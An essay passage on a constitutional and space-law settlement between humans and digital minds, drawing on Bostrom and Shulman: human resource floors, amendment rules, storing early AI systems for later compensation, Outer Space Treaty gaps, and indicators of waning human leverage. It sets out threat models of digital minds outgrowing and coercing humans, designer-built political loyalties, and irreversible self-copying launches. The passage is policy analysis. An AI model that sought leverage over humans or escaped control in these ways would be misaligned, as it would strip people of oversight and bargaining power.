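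Recent proposals are for far shorter periods than 1,000 years. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay by Thomas Larsen, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and four others, which proposes stretching the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. According to Axios, the means would be slower research, more transparency from AI developers, and a wider spread of power across companies and countries. None of these would set a long-run human share of resources or votes, but spreading power would at least make it harder for one company or government to dictate the terms later. A decade would also be long enough to negotiate a first settlement if governments began at once.

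### What to fix early and what to leave open

Drafters can fix different terms at different times. They can settle a term early if they are unlikely to regret it, and postpone one that depends on facts nobody has yet. Bostrom and Shulman recommend making the long-term future depend on the outcome of careful reflection, which requires rules that keep the choice open until that reflection is done.

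| Term | When to fix it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum floors for every human | Now | Even a quadrillionth of all resources each would take only 0.0008% of the total |
| A bar on irreversible claims | Now | Waiting costs little, but nobody could recover a galaxy from an owner who refused to leave |
| Rules for amendment | Now | Every other early term may contain mistakes |
| Storage of early AI systems | Now | Courts could compensate them later |
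| Exact shares above the floors | Later | They depend on what minds exist and what matter they can use |
| Votes for digital minds | Later | Governments could grant them at any time but hardly take them back |
| Who counts as human | Later, with a provisional rule | Nobody yet knows what uplift will produce |

The floors would be a bad deal for humans if they became the final offer. Digital minds that already had everything else would have no reason to discuss a larger human share. The settlement should therefore leave the rest undivided until both sides agree on how to split it, so that digital minds also gain from agreeing. Humans who were comfortable and in no hurry might then stall. In the meantime, short leases would let both sides use undivided matter in the Solar System without acquiring a permanent claim to it.

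The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 postponed a territorial dispute in this way. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, some of the claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them. The treaty left existing claims as they were and banned new ones while it remains in force. It has held for more than sixty years, though it has probably been easier to maintain than a treaty on space would be, because nobody has yet found a way to make large profits in Antarctica.

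Bostrom and Shulman think society may owe compensation to AIs that it restricted for public safety, and to AIs whose work brought great benefits. If developers stored copies of these early systems, people could impose strict controls now, then decide what the AIs were owed and compensate them once the danger had passed. Storage costs little, and deleting the systems would rule out compensation before anyone had decided whether it was owed.

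Amendments should require separate human and digital majorities in two votes held ten calendar years apart. The gap would seem like 10,000 years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, but human voters would need those ten years to recover from a burst of persuasion. Changing this rule should require the same procedure, or the stronger side would change it first.

For the postponed questions, a condition may work better than a date. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan becomes a rule that responds to the results rather than a fixed launch date. A settlement could similarly postpone giving digital minds the vote until independent teams could detect whether a mind's designer had built in its political loyalties. It would also need a deadline for the decision, because anyone who benefited from the delay could keep the research from ever finishing.

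### Outer space comes first

Most terms can wait a few years, but rules for space may be needed sooner. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie beyond Earth, even counting only the Solar System, so today's borders and property titles cover almost none of them. They think a race to grow is more likely than an immediate attack, because a war between equals brings heavy losses. Once one side had grown far larger, it could coerce the other with little loss to itself.

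Growth of this kind could be very fast. Suppose a factory in space used one megawatt and could copy itself every year. If materials held out, the factories would together use as much power as all humanity does today after about 24 years, and the Sun's entire output after about 68. A rival that started three years later with the same kind of factory would always have only an eighth as many factories.

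The main law on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. It forbids countries from claiming any part of space, including the Moon and planets, as territory. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on other worlds. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so private firms cannot ignore the treaty.

The treaty does not specify who owns metal dug out of an asteroid. Since 2015 American law has let US citizens and companies keep and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, hold that extraction is not in itself a territorial claim. More than 50 countries have now signed, but China and Russia have not. The treaty does protect ownership of anything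 people build on another world. A company that turned a whole asteroid into factories might therefore own all of it without anyone ever claiming the asteroid.

The Outer Space Treaty offers even less help with long-run shares. It calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", but it does not assign anyone a share or say whether mankind could include digital minds. It also does not limit how fast anyone may grow. Any country can withdraw with a year's notice, which is long enough for the factories in the example to double. A United Nations working group is due to finish drafting principles on space resources in 2027, but the principles will not be binding.

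Bostrom and Shulman want governments to supplement the treaty, to reduce the risk of conflict over space and of reckless AI development in pursuit of it. They don't draft the new rules, but three would follow from the case for keeping choices open. The first would put a fixed fraction of every celestial body that anyone mines or occupies into a trust for humans. The second would cap the share of the Solar System's energy that any one party could use before a final division. The third would ban self-copying craft from leaving the Solar System without the consent of all parties.

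The ban on departures is the most urgent of these, because nobody could reverse a launch. If a craft left at 99% of the speed of light, a radio message sent a year later would take 99 years to reach it, and no police ship would ever catch it. Departures are also easiest to police now, while only a few countries and companies can put anything into orbit. Even a ban lasting centuries would put very few galaxies out of reach.

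Future negotiators will have stronger reasons than today's to sign such rules, provided they sign before anyone has a clear lead. Agreeing to share protects a country that doesn't know whether it will win the race, but a country that expects to win gives up a great deal by agreeing.

### Signs that the moment is passing

Governments could measure human leverage by estimating how long power stations, chip factories and armed forces would keep working if all their human staff stayed at home. Engineers could test parts of the estimate in drills. If the figure rose from days to months, humans would be losing their strongest bargaining position, and if it reached years they would already have lost it. Negotiators should use the trend to estimate when human labour will become dispensable, and compare that with the time they need to ratify a treaty. If human labour will be dispensable in five years,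 a treaty that takes eight years to ratify will come too late.

In space, the warning sign would be a machine that can make most of its own parts from local material and is operating before any rule covers what its copies may take. Another would be a growing number of exemptions for military projects, because a pause that binds only civilian companies gives the advantage to whoever controls the armies. A record of who asks to postpone each open question would also help. If the requests always came from the side whose holdings were growing faster, the delays would be helping that side win rather than giving people time to learn.
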